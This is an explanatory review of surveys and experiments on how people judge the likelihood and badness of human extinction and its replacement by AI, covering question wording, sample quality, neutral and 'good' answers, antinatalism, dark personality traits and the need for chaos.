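# How people judge human extinction and the replacement of humanity by AI

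## What the studies ask and how to read them

Human extinction means the permanent end of the human species. AI succession means a future in which AI systems replace humanity as the beings who shape the world, which could happen with humans still around. For about twenty years, psychologists, futures researchers and pollsters have asked people whether they would mind one or the other, and what exactly they would mind about it.

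*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) dates the secular idea of human extinction to the Enlightenment, when thinkers began to ask whether the species could end and whether that would be bad. Religious traditions of apocalypse are much older, but many describe an upheaval that humankind survives.

### Likelihood, badness, priority and replacement

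"What people think about extinction" covers four separate judgments: how likely it is, how bad it would be, how much priority preventing it deserves, and whether a successor would make up for it. Almost any combination of views is possible. For example, a person may expect extinction and not mind, or dread it and still want public money to go to hospitals.

Likelihood is the easiest to ask about. Randle and Eckersley (2015), in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, asked 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia how likely it was that humans would "be wiped out in the next 100 years". Of these, 24% put the chance at 50% or more. This is a striking forecast, but it doesn't measure how much those people would regret human extinction.

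Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans whether human extinction within the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither, and then how bad, on a scale from 1 to 7. To measure how much priority people give to reducing the risk of extinction, they had the same participants rank it among eight goals for society, which also included better healthcare and fewer car crashes.

The priority of preventing extinction depends on how much the risk can be reduced, as well as on how likely and how bad extinction is. Expected value reasoning multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. By this reasoning, a safety measure is worth the amount by which it lowers the chance of extinction, times the badness of extinction. A measure that cuts the risk from 5% to 4% is worth one hundredth of that badness. If nobody can reduce the risk, the effort is worth nothing,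 however bad extinction would be. So people may rank preventing extinction low because they think extinction is no great loss, or because they think governments can't reduce the risk.

Replacement is the hardest topic to ask about. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies themselves describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo 2026) reports that 67% took a negative view of an AI-run future. That future still had people in it, so the answers bear on the loss of control but don't show what respondents would think if digital minds (conscious minds that run on computers) replaced humans altogether. A survey that comes closer, advertised on the philosophy news site Daily Nous in *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, includes a question about a new species of humans replacing the present one. It also distinguishes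 how bad extinction would be from how wrong it would be to cause or allow it, because someone can think a world without humans would be no worse than this one and still think it very wrong to bring that world about.

Many polls don't separate how likely people think extinction is from how much risk of it they would tolerate. Quinnipiac University, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That 73% may include both people who think extinction is probable and people who find even a remote chance of it intolerable. The choice of headline can add to the confusion. The technology think tank ITIF, in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), criticised an earlier Blue Rose survey for leading with the 69% who expected a superintelligent AI to be "mostly harmful", when the same respondents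 split almost evenly on the future of AI (44% optimistic, 41% pessimistic). Both results can be right, since people asked about AI's future might picture things other than a superintelligent AI.

### Two reasons to call extinction bad

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) distinguishes two reasons a person might call extinction bad. One is the immediate harm, since everyone now alive would die. The other is the loss of the future, meaning everyone who would otherwise have lived and everything they would have done.

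How bad extinction seems depends heavily on which of these reasons we consider. A near-extinction catastrophe would kill most people but leave enough alive for humanity to recover. Extinction is only somewhat worse than this if we count the immediate harm, but it may be vastly worse if we count the lost future. Schubert and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate, which he calls conservative, of at least ten million billion future human lives, or more than a million for each person now alive. How much this number should count depends on how good those lives would be, and on whether creating happy people makes the world better at all, which philosophers dispute.

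People may think extinction is bad because it kills people early or because it ends humanity's future. How extinction happens matters for the first reason but hardly at all for the second. If every human became sterile tomorrow, nobody would die early, but the species would be gone in little more than a century.

Coleman and colleagues had Americans rate a list of possible reasons why human extinction would be bad. The reasons rated strongest were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die. The first two concern the future, but neither is the same as Bostrom's argument, which is based on the number of lives.

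### Impartial value and successors

A future without humans need not be empty, because AIs could succeed them. Impartial value counts the same whoever has it, regardless of their species, what they are made of or when they were born. In one possible future a thousand years from now, ten billion humans live good lives. In another, ten billion digital minds live equally good lives, and humans have died out because they freely chose to have no more children, with nobody harmed. The two futures have equal impartial value.

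Someone who still prefers the human future must have some further reason, and it is often hard to tell which. It may be speciesism, which means giving a being more or less moral weight because of its species, regardless of its mental capacities. It may be attachment to one's own descendants or culture. Or the person may disagree about the facts and not believe that a computer can feel anything. On that view, the second future contains no good lives, and an impartial judge would choose the humans too. An experimenter who wants to detect speciesism therefore has to stipulate that the machines are conscious and hope that participants accept it.

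Impartial value also doesn't make anyone indifferent to how a real succession would go, because deaths along the way count in full, and so does the chance that the successors fail. In *Futures sustainability*, the futures researcher Bruce Tonn (2007) works through a version with evolution in place of AI. In his calculation, *p* is the probability that humans avoid extinction and, in Tonn's words, "transcend oblivion", *q* is the probability that new intelligent life would evolve if humans died out, and *r* is the probability that the new species would then manage what humans had not. Human extinction is the better outcome only if *q* × *r* is greater than *p*. If the new species were exactly as good at surviving as humans, *r* would equal *p*, and since *q* is less than 1, *q* × *r* would be less than *p*. Tonn concludes that humans are "earth-life's best bet", a conclusion that rests on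 these probabilities and gives humans no credit for being human. The odds might differ with AI, because people can build a successor without waiting for evolution, so *q* could be close to 1.

### From early surveys to the first experiments

Tonn was also among the first to ask the public about extinction. *Cognitive representations of the future* (Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad, 2006) reports a web survey of 572 people from 24 countries. About 45% believed that humankind would become extinct. When respondents heard the word "future", they thought, on average, of a point 15 years ahead, and their ability to imagine the future went "dark" at around 15 to 20 years.

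*Beliefs about Human Extinction* (Tonn, 2009) reports the same 45%, from almost 600 respondents. The figures match so closely that the two papers probably describe the same survey, which Randle and Eckersley date to 2004, so it should not be counted twice. Many of those who expected extinction thought it could come within 500 to 1,000 years, and others thought it was at least 5,000 years away. Secular respondents were more likely than Protestants to expect extinction. Older people and those who thought humans have little control over their future were also more likely to expect it.

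All of this concerns likelihood. For a long time there was only a guess about how bad people think extinction would be. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit guessed that most people would see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity than between that war and one that kills everyone. Parfit himself thought the second difference was greater. Schubert (2018) points out in *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism* that this guess is in effect a psychological hypothesis. In 2019, Schubert and colleagues published the first experiments to test it. They knew of no earlier research on how bad laypeople think extinction would be.

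### Experiments, scales and effect sizes

Schubert and colleagues used vignette experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a short scenario and compare the groups' judgments. One group read about a catastrophe that killed people, another about a catastrophe that made them sterile. Because the groups are assigned at random, a difference in their answers that is too large to be luck must come from the text. A plain survey cannot support that conclusion. Schubert and colleagues also found that more optimistic people judged extinction to be worse, but optimism may not be the cause, since something else could cause both.

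Most studies collect answers on rating scales, usually from 1 to 7 with 4 as the midpoint. The numbers have no unit, so a 6 for badness does not mean twice as bad as a 3. A respondent who has given near-extinction a 7, the highest rating, also cannot indicate that extinction would be a million times worse. One advantage of asking which of two differences in badness is greater, as Parfit did, is that it avoids this limit.

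An effect size measures how large a difference is, not how confident one can be that it is real. A common measure, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical spread of individual answers. Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues rated the badness of extinction at 5.56 on average, 1.56 above the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 1.71. This gives a *d* of about 0.9, a large effect. In another of their experiments, on 1,000 people, the two groups differed by a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, giving a negligible *d* of 0.07.

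Researchers preregister a study by publicly filing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, so that they cannot try many analyses and report only the one that worked. Schubert and colleagues preregistered their main British experiment and its American replication. Coleman and colleagues describe two of their five studies as preregistered.

### Who answers

An opt-in sample consists of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for pay. A nationally representative sample, in the strict sense, starts from a random draw in which nearly everyone has a chance of selection. Schubert and colleagues and Coleman and colleagues relied mainly on opt-in samples, many of them from the platform Prolific. The main British sample in the 2019 experiments was only 35% female. Randle and Eckersley also used volunteers, from a commercial panel, but set quotas so that each country's respondents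 matched its population in age, sex and region. Such a sample can still differ from the population in other ways.

Random assignment makes two groups of volunteers comparable, so an opt-in experiment can show that a change of wording changed its participants' answers. It is much weaker evidence that a certain percentage of Americans hold a view. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* mentions a comparison of six online surveys in which the average error of the opt-in samples was about twice that of the randomly recruited panels. However, Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked* notes that opt-in polls were the more accurate kind in the 2020 US presidential election.

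Opt-in samples are least reliable for measuring rare opinions, because some respondents click through without reading. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (Pew Research Center, 2024) describes a test in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. An earlier opt-in poll had reported that 20% of young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew repeated the question with a randomly recruited panel, 3% did. Careless answers could also inflate the share of people who say that human extinction would be good, which was between 6% and 10% in the samples of Coleman and colleagues. If 15 out of 100 respondents picked at random among "good", "bad" and "neither", about 5 of them would choose "good" by chance.

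Researchers use attention checks, questions that anyone who reads them will get right, to try to remove careless respondents. Coleman and colleagues excluded 13 of 198 people this way in their first American survey and 59 of 202 in their Chinese survey, which used a different recruitment company.

Chatbots that fill in surveys are a newer worry. *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (Retraction Watch, 2026) describes research in which a detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies as probably not human, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the research and built the detector, which outside researchers cannot examine.

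### Why wording matters so much here

People usually judge a risk from experience, emotion or imagination. Coleman and colleagues observe that extinction is unprecedented and abstract, so respondents fill in the details themselves. Most of their participants assumed a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering, though the questions had not specified one. A person who calls extinction "bad" may therefore mostly be judging the mass death they imagined.

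Small differences in wording can evoke feelings unrelated to the question. Schubert explains that the team replaced Parfit's "peace" with "no catastrophe" because people had warm associations with "peace". They also lowered the death toll in the middle scenario from 99% to 80% to make recovery believable. Agree-or-disagree statements have a different problem because respondents who are unsure or confused tend to agree.

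The answer format can matter even more than the wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same group first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then completed the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. It is hard to believe that these people had a settled estimate. Randle and Eckersley used an 11-point scale from "no chance, almost no chance" to "certain, practically certain", which left little room for small probabilities.

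Specialists' answers seem to vary less, at least when only the wording changes. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or a similar disaster. Its *FAQ* on the survey reports a median of 5% or 10% for each version. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapts one of those questions for the audience of an event at Harvard University, where the median before the event was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend, the question had an extra qualification, respondents picked a range instead of writing a number, and more than two years of AI progress had passed. Nobody can say how much of the gap each of these differences explains.

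## Surveys asking whether human extinction would be bad

In small online surveys that offer "neither good nor bad" as an answer, about two thirds of Americans say that human extinction would be bad. When the only answers are "bad" and "not bad", the share is closer to four fifths.

Schubert and colleagues offered only those two answers in the first study of their 2019 paper. They recruited 210 Americans and excluded 27 who didn't finish or failed an attention check. Of the remaining 183, 143 answered "bad". Coleman and colleagues offered three answers to one group of Americans in July 2022 and to another in March 2024.

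| Survey | Participants | "Bad" | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schubert and colleagues, published 2019 | 183 | 78.1% | "Not bad" 21.9% |
| Coleman and colleagues, 2022 | 185 | 68.6% | "Neither" 24.9%, "good" 6.5% |
| Coleman and colleagues, 2024 | 251 | 66.1% | "Neither" 27.1%, "good" 6.8% |

The difference between 2022 and 2024 is well within sampling error, and a Chinese sample gave similar answers (69.9% "bad"). Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction in the next 100 years, which would cut short the lives of people the respondents know. Someone who would hate for that to happen might not mind humanity ending in a million years.

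### What the neutral answer changes

Across the two American surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 67% of participants said "bad", 11 percentage points fewer than in the survey without a neutral answer. The margin of error on that gap is about 7 points. The surveys had different participants and took place in different years, so the neutral answer may not explain the whole gap. A better test would give each version of the question to a random half of the same sample.

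In the pooled surveys, about 26% chose "neither" and 7% chose "good", so 33% did not choose "bad". When the only options were "bad" and "not bad", 22% did not choose "bad". If the neutral option explains this 11-point gap, then roughly two in five of those who chose "neither" lean towards "bad" and would choose it if they had to pick a side.

Right after answering the three-way question in 2024, participants also rated how bad extinction would be, from 1 ("not bad at all") to 7 ("extremely bad"). Only 166 had answered "bad", but 185 (73.7%) gave a rating of 5 or more. So at least 19 of the 85 people who had answered "neither" or "good" then rated extinction as rather bad. The wording may have influenced them, since "how bad would it be" implies that extinction would be bad, and the scale had no option for "good".

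The average ratings in the two papers are almost identical, 5.61 for Schubert and colleagues and 5.56 for Coleman and colleagues, but the scales measured different things. Schubert and colleagues used a scale from "definitely not bad" to "definitely bad", which measures how sure people are that extinction would be bad. Someone certain that extinction would be slightly bad should give a 7 on that scale and perhaps a 2 or 3 on Coleman and colleagues' scale.

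### Reasons for calling it bad

The 2022 participants rated a list of reasons why extinction might be good or bad, from "the very weakest reason" to "the very strongest reason". They gave the highest ratings to the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of the dying. But the researchers had written the list, and agreeing with a reason is easier than thinking of one. The ratings therefore show which reasons people accept, and those may not be the ones that led them to answer "bad".

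The duty to future generations is a reason to think it would be wrong to let extinction happen, which is slightly different from how bad extinction would be. On average, participants in the 2019 survey also felt a moral obligation to prevent human extinction (5.69 out of 7), and they felt even more strongly that it needs to be prevented (6.01).

The loss of progress covers past achievements as well as future ones. People may hate the idea that everything from cathedrals to vaccines would come to nothing, without having any view about how many more people ought to live. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, an undated conference poster, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues tried to separate the wish for humanity to continue from the wish for more happy lives. They asked people to compare a humanity of 1 million people at a time lasting 300,000 years with one of 1 billion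 at a time lasting 300 years. Both scenarios contain 300 billion years of human life, and total happiness was also the same. People preferred the longer-lasting humanity.

This suggests that people value the survival of humanity for its own sake, as the researchers had predicted. But it was a first study, and participants may not have accepted that happiness was equal, since some might expect life to be more pleasant on a planet with a million people.

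### Painful and painless extinction

In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, the philosopher Torres (2025) distinguishes the process of "going extinct", which could be horrible or gentle, from the resulting state of "being extinct", in which there are no humans. A survey question about "extinction" covers both, so respondents have to decide for themselves which one to judge.

Most of Coleman and colleagues' participants pictured a catastrophe full of suffering, but about half assumed it would be sudden and half gradual. The causes people think of could explain this split. In an open-ended question, Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, asked British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Climate change came first (58%), followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics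 (37%), while 9% named AI. Climate change would presumably take decades or centuries to kill everyone, while a nuclear war might take far less time.

Coleman and colleagues also asked directly about painful and painless extinction. Participants judged painless extinction less bad than painful extinction, but on average they still considered it bad. So suffering explains only part of why people think extinction is bad.

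The rest isn't necessarily concern for humanity's future. Painless extinction could still mean that everyone dies in their sleep tonight, and most people think an early death is bad even if it doesn't hurt. The mass-sterility scenario in the later experiments by Schubert and colleagues avoids this problem.

### Expectations about the future

If the lost future is part of what makes extinction bad, people who expect a better future should judge extinction to be worse. Schubert and colleagues found this in the 2019 survey. They measured the strength of the link with a correlation coefficient, *r*, which is 0 when two answers have no straight-line relationship and 1 when they rise together perfectly. Three of the correlations with the badness of extinction matter here:

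- How good the future will be if humanity survives: *r* = 0.51
- How optimistic the person is in general: *r* = 0.32
- Whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence: *r* = 0.22

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that the other can predict. Expectations about the future predict about a quarter of the variation in badness ratings, while general optimism predicts about a tenth and the view about happy people a twentieth. The two weaker correlations are too close to rank confidently with 183 participants.

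The most obvious explanation for the strongest link is that people who expect a good future think extinction would destroy more. But the influence could run the other way, since people who are fond of humanity and hate the thought of its ending may expect a good future because of that fondness. Something else could also affect both answers, such as a low opinion of other people or a habit of ticking high numbers, since 7 meant a much better future on one scale and "definitely bad" on the other.

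General optimism might explain both answers, but it probably isn't enough. People's expectations about the future correlate at 0.51 with how bad they think extinction would be. If optimism were the only reason for this link, the correlation could be no higher than the one between optimism and that judgment, which is 0.32. This argument isn't conclusive, because Schubert and colleagues measured optimism with a single question, and a rough measure makes correlations look weaker than they are. The same paper includes an experiment that changes what people believe about the future, which is a better way to settle the direction of causation.

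In a 2018 talk about this research, Schubert suggested that pessimism about the long-term future may be a key reason why people don't consider extinction so important. He mentioned an earlier study in which participants expected the future to be slightly worse than the present. Participants in the published survey expected it to be slightly better on average, giving a mean rating of 4.48 on a scale where 4 meant "about as good as the present world". Pessimism may still explain why some people care less about extinction than others.

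The weak link with creating happy people is more surprising, because if each additional happy life makes the world better, extinction would prevent an enormous amount of good. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) found that laypeople tend to think it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. The 2019 participants leaned the same way, but only slightly, averaging 4.45 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Many philosophers are instead drawn to the view that we should make people happy but have no reason to make more happy people.

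The link is probably weak partly because people don't need this belief to think extinction is bad. Someone who gives no weight to happy people who might never exist can still object to the deaths or the loss of human progress.

### What "neither good nor bad" might mean

Across the two American surveys, 114 people said that extinction would be neither good nor bad. Some of them may not care. Others may accept extinction as natural, or think that it can't be bad once there is nobody left to mind. Some may have clicked an answer without reading the question.

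Random clicking can explain only a small part of the neutral group. People who click at random should choose "good" about as often as "neither", so even if all 29 people who chose "good" were clicking at random, we would expect only about 29 of the 114 neutral answers to be random. This estimate would be too low if careless people prefer the middle answer, which they might because it seems the safest.

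The whole group cannot be firmly indifferent either. Some people who did not answer "bad" in the 2024 survey gave extinction a high badness rating a moment later. Most of them had probably answered "neither", since only 17 people in that survey answered "good".

Some neutral answers may mean "I don't know", which was not among the options. One commenter on the Daily Nous post that invited philosophers to take a survey on extinction reported choosing "neither agree nor disagree" for many statements because nobody could know enough about the future to judge them. If professional philosophers use the middle answer this way, other people probably do too.

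Others may think the good and the bad cancel out. Caviola and colleagues found that people want more happy than unhappy people in a population before they consider it good overall. Someone who holds this view and thinks human life contains only a little more happiness than misery could conclude that losing humanity would be neither a gain nor a loss.

Even if nobody would be left to mind being extinct, the process of going extinct could still be painful. Someone who pictured the usual catastrophe full of suffering and still answered "neither" must have set that suffering aside or thought that something good made up for it. Someone who pictured a gentle decline had no such suffering to consider. Coleman and colleagues asked participants what they had assumed and made their data public, so anyone could check whether the neutral group pictured a gentler end than the others did.

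Acceptance is harder to detect. The British respondents named climate change and nuclear war as causes, and these are mostly our own doing, so they fit poorly with the idea of accepting nature's course. Religious acceptance may be more common. The psychology news site PsyPost describes five studies in which people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios than people who didn't. Believers can think that people's souls would survive the end of the species. But a person can accept something and still think it bad, as many people do with their own death, so these studies don't show that believers would answer "neither".

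### Newer surveys and interviews

The 2024 survey by Coleman and colleagues comes closest to a recent replication, and it confirmed their own 2022 result. Rethink Priorities let people answer in their own words but asked only about causes.

The social psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues have developed a questionnaire about the end of the world. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, one of the five things it measures is whether people believe the end will ultimately be good or bad. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that some people take the end of the world to mean human extinction, while others take it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a transformation that could lead to utopia. Someone who expects the end to be good may therefore be thinking of a future in which humans survive, rather than of extinction.

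ORI's *The End of the World*, a project the US National Science Foundation is funding from May 2025 to April 2028, may produce better evidence on the neutral group. It starts from the possibility that some people are indifferent to extinction or even positive about it. The researchers plan nationally representative surveys, focus groups and cognitive interviews. In cognitive interviews, people explain how they understood a question and why they chose their answer, so an interviewer can ask someone who ticked "neither" whether they meant that they don't care, that they don't know, or that nobody would be around to mind.

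## People who say human extinction would be good

In three surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 42 of 579 participants said it would be good if humanity went extinct in the next 100 years. Some may be angry at what humans do to animals and nature, or think that life contains more suffering than happiness. Others may be in despair or hate people in general, and some may have been joking or not paying attention.

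Coleman and colleagues asked only about the outcome, so even a sincere answer of "good" doesn't show whether someone would support any way of bringing it about. Someone can think the world would be better without humans and still not want everyone to stop having children, let alone be willing to kill people.

### How many of the answers are sincere

Random clicking can greatly inflate the share of respondents who say extinction would be good, while barely changing the share who say it would be bad. Suppose that 3% of people think extinction would be good and 70% think it would be bad, but one respondent in ten clicks at random on "good", "bad" or "neither". The survey would then show 6% for "good", double the true figure, and 66% for "bad".

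Random clicking probably doesn't explain most of the "good" answers, though. In the 2022 American survey, 13 people failed the attention check, and 12 of those who remained answered "good". If a random clicker had a one in four chance of passing the check, there were about 17 random clickers and about four of them passed. Those four would account for one or two of the 12 "good" answers.

But an attention check doesn't catch people who read the question and answer it as a joke. Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, show how much difference further checks can make. They repeated a US government survey in which 4% of respondents reported drinking or gargling diluted bleach to avoid infection, and at first they got the same result. They also asked about impossible things, to catch jokers and people who say yes to everything, and 5.8% of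 their first sample of 600 people reported having suffered a fatal heart attack.

In the second sample, 12 of the 473 people who passed these checks still reported swallowing a cleaning product. Only three confirmed that answer when the researchers asked about it, and two of them had swallowed the product by accident. The third claimed to be 20 years old, have four children and weigh 1,900 pounds, and explained the answer with a string of random letters. Several of the researchers work for CloudResearch, a company that sells survey screening, but the example is still convincing.

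Similar follow-up questions would help here, although nobody can verify an opinion the way they can verify a claim about drinking bleach. A survey could ask people who chose "good" whether they meant it, and then why. Someone angry about factory farming would probably mention animals, while someone in despair might write about their own life. Coleman and colleagues describe no follow-up of this kind. Their 2022 participants did rate possible reasons why extinction would be good, but only 12 people were in the "good" group, so even a clear pattern would be weak evidence.

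The rate of insincere answers also varies a lot between surveys. *Prevalence, patterns and predictors of paranormal beliefs in The Netherlands* flagged only 2.5% of participants as mischievous, compared with 21% and 22% in earlier work on conspiracy beliefs. Litman and colleagues recruited respondents for the bleach study through Lucid, and about a quarter to a third of them failed at least one check. Coleman and colleagues used Lucid for their Chinese survey but not their American ones, so the Chinese figure for "good", the highest of the three, is also the least trustworthy.

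Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, creates a bias in the other direction. *More than just noise*, a paper on careless answering, distinguishes the two. Few people want to look as if they wish for the end of humanity, so some who think extinction would be good may have answered "neither".

### Suffering, harm and the case against having children

Antinatalism, the view that having children is morally wrong, is the philosophical view closest to sincerely calling human extinction good. Its best-known defender, the philosopher David Benatar, accepts that pain is bad and pleasure is good, but he sees an asymmetry in their absence. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. A person who exists has both pain and pleasure, but if that person never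 exists, the pain is avoided, which is good, and nobody is deprived of the pleasure. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always worse than never existing. He also argues that even the best lives are very bad, and much worse than people think.

One can object that if the absence of pain is good when there is nobody to enjoy it, then the absence of pleasure should be bad when there is nobody to miss it. Even if the argument works, it gives no reason to kill anyone, because people who are already alive would miss out on future pleasure if they died, which is bad under the argument.

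Benatar also makes a misanthropic argument that we shouldn't create more humans because they do so much harm to each other, to animals and to the environment. Philosophical misanthropy is a negative moral judgment of humanity as a whole, and it doesn't require hating anyone.

Schönegger (2021), in *What’s up with anti-natalists?*, turned these arguments into statements and asked Americans how far they agreed, from 1 ("disagree") to 5 ("agree"). Meehan, Zeigler-Hill and Shackelford (2022), in *Dark personality traits and anti-natalist beliefs*, put the same statements to a larger American sample. The average ratings were:

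| Statement | Schönegger (194 people) | Meehan and colleagues (448 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Benatar's asymmetry argument in full | 2.52 | 2.73 |
| Having children is wrong because only those who exist can suffer | 2.52 | 2.29 |
| Having children is wrong because humans cause so much harm | 2.93 | 3.03 |
| Parents who expect their child to be miserable should not have children | 3.20 | 3.73 |

In both samples, the argument from harm was more popular than the arguments from suffering. If people who call extinction good share this preference, anger at humanity is a more likely motive for them than pessimism about life. That assumption is very uncertain because neither study asked about extinction.

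Surprisingly, the average person was close to neutral on whether the harm humans cause makes it wrong to have children, even though only about 7% of Americans call extinction good. If everyone accepted that statement and acted on it, humanity would die out. But some participants may have agreed that humans cause a great deal of harm without accepting that this makes having children wrong. Others may agree with most statements they are shown, which would not have raised the 7% figure because the extinction question had no "yes" option.

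The harm statement groups other people, animals and the environment together, so it can't show how many people object specifically to what humans do to nature. Neither study measured despair about the climate or support for voluntary human extinction. Support for the harm statement also wasn't very stable. Schönegger surveyed 99 people from the same group again about two months later, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and the average fell from 2.93 to 2.44 (*d* = 0.34), although Schönegger had thought agreement might rise. But only about half of the original participants were in the second survey, and those hit hardest by the pandemic may have been the least likely to return.

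### Dark traits and depression

Both studies looked at three "dark" personality traits. Psychopathy involves callousness and impulsiveness, Machiavellianism is a cynical readiness to manipulate people, and narcissism is a sense of one's own superiority. The questionnaires measure how these traits vary among ordinary people, so a high score is not a diagnosis.

Schönegger found strong correlations between antinatalist views and two of the traits. The table gives correlations with total agreement across the four statements:

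| Trait | First survey (194 people) | Second survey (99 people) | First survey, nobody excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Narcissism | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

The last column includes 82 people whom Schönegger had excluded because they couldn't give a minimally satisfactory summary of what they had just read. Adding them back barely changes the correlations with psychopathy and Machiavellianism, but it raises the correlation with narcissism from 0.29 to 0.47. Careless answering could explain the increase. People who agree with every statement will agree both that others see them as natural leaders and that having children is wrong, which creates a correlation between two things that may be unrelated. Litman and colleagues saw the same problem in their first sample, where reports of dangerous cleaning predicted 27% of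 the variation in health symptoms among people who had failed a check, but only 3.5% among everyone else.

The correlation with psychopathy is more convincing because it also appeared in the second survey and in the study by Meehan and colleagues, who removed 56 people for careless or unusual answers. They divided each trait into parts and found the clearest links with the most hostile parts. "Meanness", the callous side of psychopathy, correlated at about 0.4 with the two arguments from suffering and at 0.26 with the argument from harm. It had almost no correlation (0.05) with the mild statement about parents who expect their child to be miserable, which many people accept. So dark traits are associated with the claim that nobody should have children, but not with the milder statement.

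The reason may be that people with these traits care less about conventional morality and are more willing to accept a shocking conclusion. Both studies suggest a similar explanation. The traits may also be linked to a bleak view of the world. Among Meehan and colleagues' participants, people who saw the world as dull and ugly were more likely to agree that having children is wrong because of suffering (*r* = 0.35 for the short version), and people who saw it as dangerous were more likely to accept the argument from harm (*r* = 0.28).

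Depression may matter as much as personality. In Schönegger's first survey, it correlated at 0.54 with antinatalist views and statistically accounted for part of the link between psychopathy and those views. Depressed people may judge all lives by their own. Schönegger also considers that mildly depressed people may see life more accurately, but the data can't show whether they do. Participants answered all the questions at about the same time, so the survey also can't rule out that antinatalist beliefs make people depressed.

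Benatar's argument for antinatalism is about sparing people pain. If the same concern moved most ordinary people who agree with antinatalism, we would expect callous people to agree less, but they agree more. Still, a correlation of 0.4 leaves 84% of the variation in agreement unexplained, so plenty of people could agree out of compassion. Neither study measured empathy directly or asked people why they agreed. Schönegger didn't recruit philosophers or self-described antinatalists, so we can't tell from the results what motivates them.

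The evidence on antinatalism is also weaker than these correlations suggest, because nobody had tested whether the four statements measure it well. Schönegger, Maier and Bastos later developed a better questionnaire in *Introduction and Validation of the Short Antinatalism Scale (S-ANS)*, starting with 22 statements from the philosophical literature and running four preregistered studies with 1,088 participants.

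### The need for chaos

Some people may like the idea of a catastrophe because they want to see society collapse. In *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) call this the need for chaos and define it as a wish to start afresh by destroying the existing order. Across eight American surveys with 10,921 participants, they found it mainly in people who want to dominate others but feel marginalized. Most people scored low, and the average in the first survey was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

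One statement on their questionnaire describes fantasising about a natural disaster that wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again. That disaster stops short of extinction, and someone who hopes to rise in the new order needs other people to survive. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a person wants humanity to go extinct.

In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 12,250 people in four countries and grouped them by similar answers. The "high chaos" group averaged 6.09 out of 7 on the disaster fantasy. It made up 3% of the sample in Britain, 5% in the United States, 8% in Australia and 10% in Canada. Another group, the "rebuilders" (8% to 13%), wanted to tear down institutions but averaged 3.48 on the disaster fantasy, which indicates slight disagreement.

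The high chaos group is about as small as the group who call extinction good, and it has the same problem with insincere answers. Its members averaged about 6 on every statement, from burning society down to enjoying foreign disasters. Agreeing with any of the seven statements counts as favoring chaos, so anyone who agrees with everything lands in this group. People in the two countries with the highest rates were also surveyed by a different company from people in the other two, so the difference in rates may reflect who was on the panels. In a third group, whose answers were near the middle of the scale, British and American members tended to admit that they don't always take surveys seriously.

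Petersen and colleagues tried to account for people who agree with every statement by adding two statements in favour of order, and the overall spread of scores hardly changed. However, Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, found that answers to those two statements were only weakly related to answers to the other seven. Someone can care little about order without wanting destruction, so the added statements may not be a good way to detect people who agree with everything.

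Among 817 German-speaking participants, the average score for the disaster fantasy was 1.60 out of 7, and at least half gave the lowest answer. People with a greater need for chaos were somewhat more misanthropic (*r* = 0.29). The misanthropy questions were about bitterness, including hatred towards mankind or part of it, which is closer to personal hostility than to a philosopher's moral judgment.

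### Approving of extinction and being willing to kill

These surveys measure different attitudes. Coleman and colleagues asked whether an outcome would be good. Schönegger, like Meehan and colleagues, asked whether it is wrong to have children, which is a different question from whether everyone should stop. The need-for-chaos questionnaire measures destructive wishes and fantasies. None of the surveys included a question about whether participants would help bring about human extinction.

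Someone who says human extinction would be good may still be unwilling to cause it, just as someone might think it good if a dictator died of a heart attack but refuse to poison him. They may also be thinking of a peaceful end in which people stop having children, although that would take slightly more than 100 years unless some people died early.

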